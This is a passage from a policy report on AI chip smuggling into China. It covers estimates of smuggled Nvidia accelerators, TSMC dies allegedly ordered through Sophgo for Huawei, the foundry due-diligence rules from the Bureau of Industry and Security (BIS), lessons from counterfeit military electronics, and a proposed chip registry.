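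Epoch AI then reduces the total by about 20% for mistaken reports and divides it by the share of smuggling that it thinks has become known, with a median of 25%. In a simplified version of this calculation, the midpoints for Super Micro and Megaspeed, plus the smaller cases in full, come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Reducing that by 20% and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000, close to Epoch AI's own median of 530,000 for this method. The result depends heavily on the share assumed to be known, rising to 1.5 million if it is 10% and falling to 250,000 if it is 60%.

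So the detection rate alone can produce nearly the whole range, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that an investigator who catches one smuggler often uncovers earlier shipments too. (It is not entirely consistent about the upper limit, which it gives as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.)

The second estimate starts from sales inside China, using Grunewald and Fist's method of multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor. It sets a higher ceiling for the months of the H20 ban to allow for dealers like Gate of the Era. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and scales up the result to include the rest. This gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

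Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the first. The combined range is narrower than either original, partly because averaging lets a high draw from one method cancel a low draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the two methods make unrelated errors, but they share some of the same cases. A fairer range would probably be closer in width to the original two.

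A third estimate comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. The table shows 90% intervals in brackets, as compiled by Epoch AI.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
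| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all rely on the same few newspaper reports from the summer of 2024. ChinaTalk based its 2025 figure on Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and half of Epoch AI's model follows theirs. The estimates differ mostly in which chips they assume were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and fewer A100s in 2024, and more Blackwell chips in 2025.

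Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, because exporters would have strong reason to hide the shipments from Malaysian customs, while importers who break no Chinese law would have little reason to lie to Chinese customs. At $227,000 per server, the price in the Thai order, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 14,000 servers with 113,000 chips, which is consistent with the estimates for a single route. But the two countries' figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips.

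C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025, worth only $13.4 million. It counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and smugglers have a reason to leave those names out.

### China's share and Nvidia's "drop in the bucket"

Under Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. China had also acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production, so the smuggled share would be about 19% at the low end of Epoch's range and 57% at the high end.

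Other published shares are lower, partly because they measure different things. Grunewald and Fist put smuggled chips at 1% to 40% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024 alone, with a median of 10%. Their median for inference (running finished models) was 6%, because the H20s that China could then import legally are better suited to inference than to training. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but this includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 would be 24% of that total.

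Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. This is roughly fair globally, since 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But they would be a third of China's, which export controls are meant to limit. Nvidia also has reasons to play the problem down, because it has already been paid for most diverted chips and a large official estimate could lead to stricter rules. US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in its due diligence (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

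Nvidia could help settle the dispute by counting the chips held by other big buyers in Southeast Asia. Its count at Megaspeed's sites is one of the few cases in which anyone has compared the chips a large customer imported with the chips in its data centers. More counts like this would give researchers a measured rate of missing chips, so they would no longer have to borrow a detection rate from studies of tax evasion.

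## Chips made for Huawei under another company's name

Some accelerators that Huawei sells as its own contain silicon made in Taiwan. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, opened an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's most advanced AI chip, and found that TSMC had made part of it. When the finding became public in October 2024, US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei for four years. TSMC had apparently made the part for another Chinese company, Sophgo.

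The factory had the wrong customer in its records before it made the chip, and it probably also had a mistaken idea of what the chip could do. In the smuggling cases, by contrast, someone lied about a finished Nvidia product.

### The ban on supplying Huawei

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade restriction list, in 2019, according to Taipei Times. Exporters need a licence to supply companies on the list. US law can also apply to a factory in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses these. Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

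The October 2022 controls on advanced chips also apply to TSMC, so it needs a licence to make a chip above the performance threshold for any Chinese customer. TSMC could therefore fill an order for Ascend parts in Sophgo's name without a licence only if it believed that the customer was not Huawei and that the chip was below the threshold.

### How a teardown identifies the maker

A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. It prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, then cuts the disc into rectangles called dies. A packaging company mounts one or more dies on a base, often with memory beside them, and seals them in a case. Huawei's Ascend chips have its name on the case, which hides the die.

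In a teardown, a laboratory removes the chip's case, photographs the die and examines slices of it under an electron microscope. Dies often carry tiny markings from the designer or the foundry. Each foundry's process also has characteristic dimensions, such as transistor spacing and the thickness of the wiring layers, which the laboratory can compare with those of chips from known makers. The photographs can also show whether two dies have the same layout.

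A laboratory can identify the foundry that made a die by taking apart a single accelerator, without help from Huawei or its suppliers. But a teardown cannot show who placed the order or how many dies the foundry made. TSMC had lawfully made an earlier Ascend chip before the ban, so a TSMC die in a Huawei product could in principle have come from old stock. Ruling that out required comparing the die with TSMC's order records.

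TechInsights told TSMC about its findings before publishing them, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. Li adds that TSMC reported the matter after receiving a suspicious order for a chip resembling the Huawei processor. If so, TSMC could recognize the design, at least after it had a reason to look.

Teardowns would not have helped in the Nvidia cases, where the chips were genuine.

### The orders from Sophgo

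Unnamed sources told Reuters that the die TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B, in an account the South China Morning Post carried in April 2025. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo. In October 2024, Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and said it had given TSMC a report to prove it.

The denial is hard to reconcile with a match. A server can be resold without the first buyer's knowledge, but an accelerator has to be designed around its main die. If the match is right, either Sophgo ordered a die that Huawei had designed, or Huawei built its best accelerator around a Sophgo chip. The second seems much less likely.

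The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, Verdict reports. BIS added 16 companies to the Entity List that month, 14 in China and two in Singapore. BIS said the companies "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei", according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. Listing is an administrative decision that requires no trial, so the claim that Sophgo ordered dies for Huawei remains an allegation.

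Sophgo designs and sells its own chips, so a foundry that checked whether it was a real chip designer would have found that it was. Some accounts call the companies that placed the orders "shell companies", but that term describes Sophgo poorly.

### Two or three million dies

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei obtained as many as two million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The headline is misleading because a die is not a finished accelerator. The 910B has one main die, but its successor, the 910C, has two, so two million dies would make about one million 910Cs. This agrees with the figure in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee*. Other analysts estimated nearly three million matching dies, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty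 in U.S. Probe* (2025).

Even the lower estimate is large compared with the smuggling of Nvidia chips. On its published specifications, a 910B has roughly a third of an H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Two to three million dies would then equal about 650,000 to one million H100s, against Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling into China by the end of 2025. So orders in one company's name may have given China as much computing power as all the smuggling rings together. (The comparison flatters Huawei somewhat, because some dies fail during packaging and each accelerator also needs scarce high-bandwidth memory.)

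Huawei kept using the dies it already had after the shipments stopped. A later TechInsights teardown found TSMC dies and older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both memory makers say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would take 1.2 million dies. At that rate, three million dies would last two and a half years, even if Huawei got none from Chinese foundries.

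### A possible billion-dollar penalty

In April 2025, Reuters' sources said TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the Commerce Department's investigation. No penalty or settlement had become public by early December 2026.

TrendForce notes that the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the unauthorized transactions. A $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million in sales, or about $170 to $250 per die. That was a small account for TSMC, whose revenue in 2024 alone was about $90 billion. Its size may help explain why nobody examined the account more closely, but it is a poor excuse given what the dies were for.

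BIS has punished other suppliers. In June 2026, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence between September 2020 and September 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Sensors matter far less to AI than accelerator dies. Bosch's case was also simpler than TSMC's, because the buyers were Huawei companies. The government may have to show that TSMC had "knowledge" of Huawei's involvement, which under US export rules includes being aware of a high probability that Huawei was involved, so it matters what TSMC could have inferred from the order.

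### What a foundry can see in a design

A foundry always knows which manufacturing process it is using and how big the die is. From these it can estimate the number of transistors, using a formula that BIS later wrote into its rules:

approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimeter × die area in square millimeters

TSMC's 7-nanometer process, which it used for the Sophgo chip, fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a 600-square-millimeter die would have about 54 billion. Phone processors are much smaller, and few products other than data-center chips need a die that size. The layout can contain further clues, such as connections for high-bandwidth memory and large blocks of identical arithmetic circuits.

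BIS had told foundries to look for such signs a year before the teardown. In October 2023 it listed as a red flag any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer said about its performance. A foundry that saw one had to investigate and, if it could not resolve the doubt, ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

In the preamble to its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, BIS acknowledged that this had not been enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the performance limits. A foundry that ships bare dies for another company to package may not know how many will go into one product, or with what memory. Contracts can forbid the foundry to analyze a customer's confidential design file, and even with the file it may struggle to work out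 how fast the chip will be.

These difficulties are real but apply mainly to borderline chips. TSMC could also have asked where Sophgo's products were going. A company that had sold a million or more data-center accelerators under its own name would have been one of China's largest suppliers, and TSMC could have called its customers.

### The presumption in the January 2025 rule

After the discovery, the Republican congressman John Moolenaar described a "catastrophic failure of export control policy", Evertiq reported. BIS announced its response and the new Entity List additions on 15 January 2025 in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. Foundries had to comply with the new rule from 31 January.

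The rule reversed the burden of proof. Previously a foundry could treat a chip as unrestricted unless something suggested otherwise. Now BIS presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one is a restricted data-center chip, and the foundry needs a licence to ship it anywhere in the world. BIS chose the process as the starting point because a foundry can verify it without relying on the customer. The original rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

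- The designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS approved 33 designers at the outset, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agrees to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
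- One of 24 approved packaging companies does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The count covers all the dies in the package, so a foundry can no longer clear a die without knowing what package it will go into.

This would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders. As a mainland Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorized. TSMC or an approved packager would have had to provide a transistor count for its chips, and a large 7-nanometer accelerator die would have well over 30 billion transistors.

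Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on the restricted or presumed-restricted chips they make for authorized designers. Each report names the designer, lists each product and the quantity sold, and includes a know-your-customer form. The form has questions such as whether the final destination is a freight forwarder or anyone seems to be paying too much. An unresolved "yes" to any of them counts as a red flag.

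Order quantities are useful to collect because a small designer that suddenly ordered hundreds of thousands of large dies would stand out. But the reports cover only authorized designers, so they leave out the kind of customer that caused the problem. If a Chinese company's chip qualifies on its transistor count, BIS does not learn about it from these reports.

### Chinese orders until November 2026

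There is little evidence of the rule's effect. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that, according to a Reuters source, some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometer process until 19 November 2026. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. The designers' orders may have been legal, since TSMC could still check certain Chinese designs itself and clear those outside the controls. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that in August 2026 a member of the House was still calling for the government to enforce the rule.

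BIS has also been slow to vet designers. The original rule required a designer in a qualifying country to apply for approval by 13 April 2026 to keep its authorized status, which would then last 180 days from the application. A few days before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. BIS expected about 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers as a result. Until the new deadline, a designer can keep its authorized status without being vetted by BIS.

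According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule that restricted remote access also gave designers who are neither approved nor authorized fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. The Straits Times reports that TSMC can no longer clear affected Chinese customers' chips by checking the designs, and that the company has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a US licence. Chinese designers will generally have to use 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

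The new rule is much harder to evade with a false specification, but it affects many harmless products. The 16- and 14-nanometer processes are about a decade old, and Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the change threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. Samsung has reportedly suspended some shipments too.

A foundry still has to find out whether a customer outside China is acting for someone inside it. The Korean newspaper *ETNews* (2026) reports that BIS cut back the approved-packager route to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. TSMC's new guidance calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States. Sophgo was openly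 Chinese, so the new limits on Chinese designers would catch a similar order today. If a Taiwanese or European company placed the order on a Chinese company's behalf, TSMC would have to rely on the ownership checks.

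## Counterfeit parts in military and network electronics

The US military was finding counterfeit chips in its supplies long before anyone smuggled AI accelerators. Congress, the Pentagon and the electronics industry have tried for more than 15 years to keep them out. False labels, forged papers and a string of companies between the source and the user also appear in the AI chip cases, but the goods are mostly very different. A typical counterfeit part sells for between one and a hundred dollars, and the main worry is that it will fail inside an aircraft or a missile.

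### The Commerce Department's survey

In 2007 the Navy's aviation command suspected that counterfeit parts were making its weapons less reliable, and it asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to study the problem. The resulting *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010) covers 2005 to 2008. BIS, which had the legal power to demand answers, sent questionnaires of about 80 questions to chip makers, distributors, circuit-board assemblers, defense contractors and military organizations. Of the 387 that replied, 152 had come across at least one counterfeit.

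The number of counterfeit incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to an estimated 9,356 in 2008, but these figures are rough. An incident can involve one part or a thousand, and BIS counted suspected fakes along with confirmed ones because some companies could not afford the tests to confirm them. Makers of the genuine parts reported 8,644 of the 2008 incidents. Everyone else reported 712, a much smaller rise from 499 in 2005. BIS noted that better detection and record-keeping may explain part of the overall increase. But most organizations kept no records of counterfeits, so the totals may be too low even if the trend is exaggerated.

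Among microcircuits, which include processors and memory chips, the most common counterfeit was a used part that someone had re-marked as a higher grade. Among simpler components, such as capacitors and diodes, it was an outright fake that did not work. In 2008, 57% of incidents involved parts still in production, so counterfeiters were not concentrating on old parts that had become hard to find.

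The risk of getting counterfeit parts depended heavily on where a company bought them. In the survey, 44 of the 53 unauthorized distributors had encountered counterfeits, compared with 10 of the 45 authorized ones. Unauthorized distributors may also look harder for counterfeits because they know their sources are risky, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The military's storage practices made counterfeits hard to trace. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supplies about 90% of the armed forces' repair parts, and 87% of its organizations in the survey kept identical parts from different suppliers in the same bin. If a part from such a bin turned out to be fake, nobody could tell who had sold it. Of the fourteen military organizations that had found counterfeits, only one had filed an incident report.

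### The Senate inquiry and the GAO's undercover purchases

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012), which opened an inquiry in March 2011, reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the defense supply chain, involving more than a million parts and more than 650 suppliers. Its staff followed over 100 of these cases back through the chain and traced more than 70% of the suspect parts to China.

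In one case, parts used in electronic filters for a Navy helicopter had changed hands five times before a Raytheon subcontractor bought them, and neither Raytheon nor the Defense Department knew that they came from a company in Shenzhen. In another, a Chinese supplier picked 18 memory chips and sent them to a distributor for testing. They passed, and the supplier then sold more than ten thousand chips, which the defense contractor L-3 accepted without further independent tests. Because the supplier had chosen the samples, the tests were good evidence only about those 18 chips.

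Most of the 1,800 cases had apparently never reached the Defense Department or the police. Companies and agencies can share warnings through the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a database of defective and suspect parts, but they filed only 271 reports in 2009 and 2010. Boeing did not tell the Navy about a suspect part in a patrol aircraft until the committee started asking.

The committee also wanted to know how easily someone could buy counterfeits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, invented a company with fictitious employees and a website, and applied to join three online marketplaces for military-grade parts. Two admitted it without contacting its references. As described in GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators then bought 16 parts, each time choosing from among the cheapest offers:

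- Seven were rare or obsolete parts, and a laboratory judged all seven to be suspected counterfeits.
- Five were real part numbers with a manufacturing date later than the last one on which the maker had produced them. All five were suspected counterfeits too.
- Four had part numbers that the investigators knew did not exist. Vendors supplied them anyway.

The GAO warned against treating its result of 16 out of 16 as a rate. One would expect the most fakes among hard-to-find parts bought at the lowest price, and nine of the 16 purchases could not have been genuine. The test results for the other seven, all rare parts, are more useful. All seven failed a visual inspection but passed a soldering test, and two looked normal under a scanning electron microscope. On one, a solvent uncovered traces of a different maker's name and part number.

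### Onur Aksoy's counterfeit Cisco equipment

The counterfeiting case most like the AI server cases involved complete network devices. Onur Aksoy of Florida pleaded guilty in June 2023 to conspiring to traffic in counterfeit goods and to commit fraud. In May 2024 a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Massive Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent and Counterfeit Cisco Networking* (2024). He also agreed to pay Cisco $100 million.

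Aksoy ran at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay. They sold tens of thousands of devices, typically older and cheaper models that counterfeiters in China had altered and repackaged as new, more expensive Cisco equipment. The business took in more than $100 million. Some of the devices ended up in hospitals, in classified information systems and in systems that supported fighter jets. (The Justice Department has valued the goods inconsistently. The sentencing release gives a retail value of hundreds of millions of dollars, while its case page, U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Onur Aksoy (Pro Network)*, puts new, genuine versions at over a billion.)

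Between 2014 and 2022, US customs officers seized about 180 shipments of counterfeit Cisco devices on their way to Aksoy's companies. Cisco sent him seven letters between 2014 and 2019 telling him to stop, and he had his lawyer answer at least two of them with forged documents. Yet agents did not search his warehouse until July 2021, and for the seven years before that, the seizures seem to have been little more than a business expense for him.

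Cisco's software included a check to authenticate the hardware, but the Justice Department says the counterfeiters often added components to get around it. A check inside the device was therefore not enough to stop people who handled it and wanted to defeat the check.

### Section 818 and the purchasing rules

Congress acted before the Senate committee had finished its report. President Obama signed the defense authorization act for 2012 on 31 December 2011, and section 818 of that act placed three main duties on large defense contractors:

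- Buy electronic parts from the original maker or its authorized sellers where possible.
- Report counterfeit and suspected counterfeit parts to GIDEP within 60 days.
- Bear the cost of replacing counterfeits. Until then, contractors could often charge the government for repairing their own mistakes.

In May 2014 the Defense Department added the reporting duty to its purchasing rules and required contractors to maintain systems to detect and avoid counterfeits. The rules generally covered contractors with at least $50 million in government contracts, who had to pass the requirements on to their subcontractors. A contractor could recover its costs only if the department had approved its detection system, the government had supplied the part and the contractor had reported the problem in time. A 2016 rule specified when contractors could use other suppliers. In November 2019 the government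 extended the reporting duty to all federal contractors for certain critical items, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

The new duties seem to have changed how contractors buy. GAO interviewed seven large contractors for *Counterfeit Parts* (2016), and all seven had set up detection systems. Contractors and defense agencies said they were finding fewer counterfeits, partly because they had become stricter about which independent distributors they used. Making contractors pay for replacements could plausibly have this effect, but the evidence is the contractors' own accounts.

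The record on reporting is much worse. Agencies and contractors filed 526 reports of suspected counterfeits with GIDEP in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, most of them in the first two years. The early peak was partly due to the Senate's attention and an amnesty that let companies file without naming the supplier. By mid-2013, before the purchasing rules took effect, the year's reports were on course to be half the 2011 total, according to ERAI (2013), a company that collects reports of suspect parts for paying members.

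The GAO found good reasons to doubt that fewer reports meant fewer counterfeits. DLA filed only nine reports in five years. Military staff had labeled 268 parts as suspected counterfeits in a separate Navy system, but only 10 of those had clearly reached GIDEP. ERAI received more than 4,000 reports over roughly the same period, over seven times as many as GIDEP, and officials attributed the difference largely to anonymity. According to *Fake parts* (Losey and Gould, 2022), the Pentagon was still placing "a renewed emphasis on reporting" in December 2022.

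ERAI's more recent counts of suspect counterfeit and nonconforming parts have been fairly flat. It recorded 768 in 2022 and 786 in 2023. The total jumped to 1,055 in 2024, but that included 248 fan assemblies that the US government reported in one batch (Akhoundov, *2024 Annual Report*). In 2025 the total was 748, about two thirds of which were suspected counterfeits (Akhoundov, *2025 Annual Report*).

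Chip sales grew by about 26% in 2025, so a rise in counterfeits would not have been surprising. Akhoundov suggests that AI chips, which accounted for about 35% of the growth, are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and governments regulate them. This fits the lack of evidence for a large trade in fake accelerators in China. AI may still cause counterfeiting indirectly. According to Evertiq's *HTV Alter Technology's Klaudia Cyzio on component shortages and grey market* (2026), demand for AI hardware has made ordinary components scarce and is pushing manufacturers to buy outside official channels, where counterfeits are more common. Super Micro appeared among ERAI's reported brands for the first time in 2025, though the annual report does not describe the part.

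### Test standards, plant DNA and SHIELD

Contractors that buy outside authorized channels have to rely on testing. The engineering body SAE International publishes the main standards. AS5553, which the Defense Department adopted in 2009, covers how companies that build complete systems should avoid, detect and dispose of counterfeits. AS6171, from 2016, sets out how laboratories should carry out each test, with more tests for riskier parts.

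The standards call for several kinds of test because a counterfeit often works. Of the suspected counterfeits that ERAI recorded in 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one, so two-thirds of those with a known result had passed. Akhoundov points out that the true share may be higher, because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports. A worn or lower-grade chip can run normally in a laboratory but fail a year later, or at the temperatures inside a missile.

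To speed up authentication, the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) began requiring suppliers in 2012 to mark certain high-risk microcircuits with ink containing plant DNA, which a laboratory could match to the company that applied it. Chip makers objected that this company may not have made the chip. A distributor that unknowingly bought fakes would mark them the same way as genuine parts. DLA later dropped the requirement for suppliers and began marking the parts at its own test center in Ohio, so the mark at least shows that the agency has handled the part.

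In 2014 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a program called SHIELD to develop a "dielet", a chip about a tenth of a millimeter across that would cost less than a cent and sit inside another chip's package. The dielet would hold a secret key and sensors that revealed tampering. To check a part, a user would touch it with a probe, which would send the dielet's coded reply to a server for verification.

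Dielets did not come into general use, probably in large part because every chip maker would have had to change its packaging, while most of the benefit would have gone to whoever bought the part on the open market years later. Dielets also cannot be added to chips already in circulation, and obsolete parts made up 60% of those reported to ERAI in 2025. AI accelerators are much better suited to the idea. They are new, a few companies design nearly all of them, and a secret key adds almost nothing to a price of tens of thousands of dollars. The key can also be part of the processor itself, whereas a dielet had no electrical connection to the chip it was meant to authenticate.

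### Applying the lessons to AI chips

Labels are no more reliable on AI servers than on memory chips, but smugglers use false labels for the opposite purpose from counterfeiters, who label poor parts as good ones. In the Houston case, workers allegedly put SANDKYAN labels on genuine Nvidia boards, apparently to make valuable goods look unremarkable. Testing would expose either kind of false label. A buyer who has paid for a premium part has a reason to test it, but a customs officer usually does not.

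Provenance is the best protection against counterfeits, but it is less useful against smuggling, because it shows where a chip came from and export controls depend on where it goes next. Complete and honest papers from Nvidia to Lenovo to Hao Global would have shown that the H100s were genuine, but not that they were going to Shenzhen. Authorized channels also offer less protection against smuggling. The Tampa defendants allegedly bought from a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's GPUs.

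Comparing quantities can reveal both counterfeiting and smuggling. The connector maker Omnetics learned that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had ever manufactured, so it knew without examining any connectors that some of the stock had to be fake or nonexistent. For smuggled chips, the warning sign is a shortfall, as in the auditors' count at Company-1.

Shared incident reports can reveal repeat offenders if people file them and name the supplier. One distributor appeared in 30 GIDEP reports, all filed by a single manufacturer within seven months. That manufacturer already knew about the problem, so its reports mainly helped others. Almost half of the 526 reports named no supplier, and defense agencies usually let only other government bodies see theirs.

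No equivalent of GIDEP seems to exist for suspicious orders of AI chips. If one had existed, Super Micro's hold on Megaspeed could have alerted other server makers and Nvidia. ERAI's experience suggests that such a system should keep the reporting company's name confidential. DLA's experience suggests that it should accept well-founded suspicions, because DLA demanded much more certainty than others before filing a report and filed almost none. An honest company could lose its suppliers over a rumor, so anyone named in a report would need a way to respond.

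Liability is the most promising lesson for AI chips, although there is little evidence that it worked. Under section 818, a contractor generally pays to replace a counterfeit even if its supplier deceived it. By contrast, the "knowledge" standard for diverted chips gives sellers some reason not to ask too many questions. If Lenovo had faced a penalty for the diverted baseboards regardless of what it knew, it would have had a stronger motive to find out how a firm with almost no assets could pay for them.

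Strict liability might also lead sellers to turn away small or unfamiliar customers, especially in Southeast Asia. One compromise, based on the defense rules, is to give sellers some relief from liability if they keep up a good checking system and report problems promptly. The conditions would have to be easier to meet than the three the Pentagon set in 2014. Few contractors could have met all three, so most had little to gain from reporting early.

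### Willing buyers

Most methods that exposed counterfeits depended on a dissatisfied or suspicious customer. The comparison with smuggling is weakest here, because the final buyer of a smuggled chip is usually willing. The table lists the seven most common methods in BIS's survey for 2008 and describes how each would work on a diverted accelerator.

| How companies learned of counterfeits | Incidents, 2008 | Use against a diverted AI chip |
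|---|---|---|
| A customer returned the part as defective | 1,261 | None, because the chip works |
| The part was defective or performed poorly | 1,116 | None, for the same reason |
| Markings, appearance or condition | 929 | Only if someone has relabeled it |
| Notice from the original maker | 835 | Possible, if the maker learns where the chip is |
| Testing | 776 | Shows what the chip is, but not whether it may be there |
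| A customer suspected a counterfeit | 693 | Little, because the customer usually knows |
| Notice from US customs | 604 | Good, if officers open the right crate |

Only the customs notices are largely applicable to smuggled chips, and they account for about a tenth of the incidents in the table. Smuggled chips are also harder for customs officers to police, because a counterfeit is illegal wherever they find it, while an Nvidia server is legal in most places.

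Counterfeiting also differs from diversion in its effect on the maker, because a counterfeit can take a sale away. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that counterfeits cost US chip companies more than $7.5 billion a year in lost revenue, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee, though a trade group has reasons to choose a high number. The lost sales may help explain why makers reported 92% of the incidents in the survey for 2008. Diversion doesn't cost Nvidia sales in this way, although it could still harm the company's reputation or lead to penalties.

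However, some people in a smuggling scheme are deceived, and the methods used against counterfeits work well for them. Super Micro's compliance staff were in much the same position as a contractor with a bin of fake memory chips, since the replicas in Company-1's warehouse were meant to fool their auditors. Warehouse operators, insurers and banks can also find that the goods they have been handling don't match the paperwork, as the logistics company in the Houston case did.

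Honest buyers of second-hand accelerators would also benefit from checks. As the first large AI clusters age, more used chips will come onto the market, and their buyers will want to know that the chips are genuine, not stolen and no more worn than the seller claims. If they could look this up in exchange for registering the purchase, many would have a reason to register, though buyers of smuggled chips would still have strong reasons not to.

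## A registry of AI chips

A chip registry is a record of each chip's identity, owner and location, updated whenever the chip changes hands. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald argued that the lack of a registry is a main reason the export rules are hard to enforce, since inspectors can't tell that a chip is missing unless they know where it should be. Fist and Grunewald proposed that BIS collect the records and inspect a small random sample of the chips. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described the registry as something BIS could set up, so nobody has practical experience with one.

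### What owners would report

Under the 2023 plan, exporters would need a licence, which BIS would normally grant and which would require them to report their sales. Owners would then tell BIS when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip.

In 2025 Grunewald and Fist published a leaner version, which they think BIS could run with its existing budget and legal powers. It replaces the licence with a duty to notify BIS of transfers, and they drafted the rule. For each item, the owner before the transfer would report the serial number, the product name, the export classification and whether the item is lost. The owner would also give the expected transfer dates and contact details for the next owner and whoever runs the new site. A lease would not count as a change of ownership, but moving chips between two buildings of the same company would count as a change of location.

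| Event | What goes on record | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | A unique identifier, in designs that start at the factory | Presumably the maker |
| Export | Serial number, product, new owner and site | The exporter |
| Resale or move | The same details for the new owner or site | The owner before the transfer |
| Repair | Nothing specific, though a trip to a workshop would probably count as a move | The owner |
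| Scrapping or loss | That the chip no longer exists or is missing | The owner |

A registry of AI chips needs to account for repairs. When a technician replaces a failed GPU on an eight-GPU baseboard, the board keeps its serial number even though one of its chips has changed. A registry that lists only boards or servers would gradually stop matching the chips inside them.

The draft rule would also miss some of the sales in the court cases. It covers only transfers that involve a foreign party or place and exceed 100 items in three months. The export category it uses covers computers and assemblies, so a server with eight accelerators would probably count as one item. Lenovo believed Hsu's first 60 baseboards were staying in the United States, so it would have had nothing to report. The alleged Tampa order for ten supercomputers would have been too small to report. The 2023 plan would exempt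 only purchases of about eight chips or fewer, which seems a better threshold.

Reports would be due by the end of the month after the transfer. In the New York case, reports on the servers that allegedly left for China between late April and mid-May 2025 would have been due by the end of May or the end of June. The registry could help investigators trace a shipment, but reports would rarely arrive in time to stop it.

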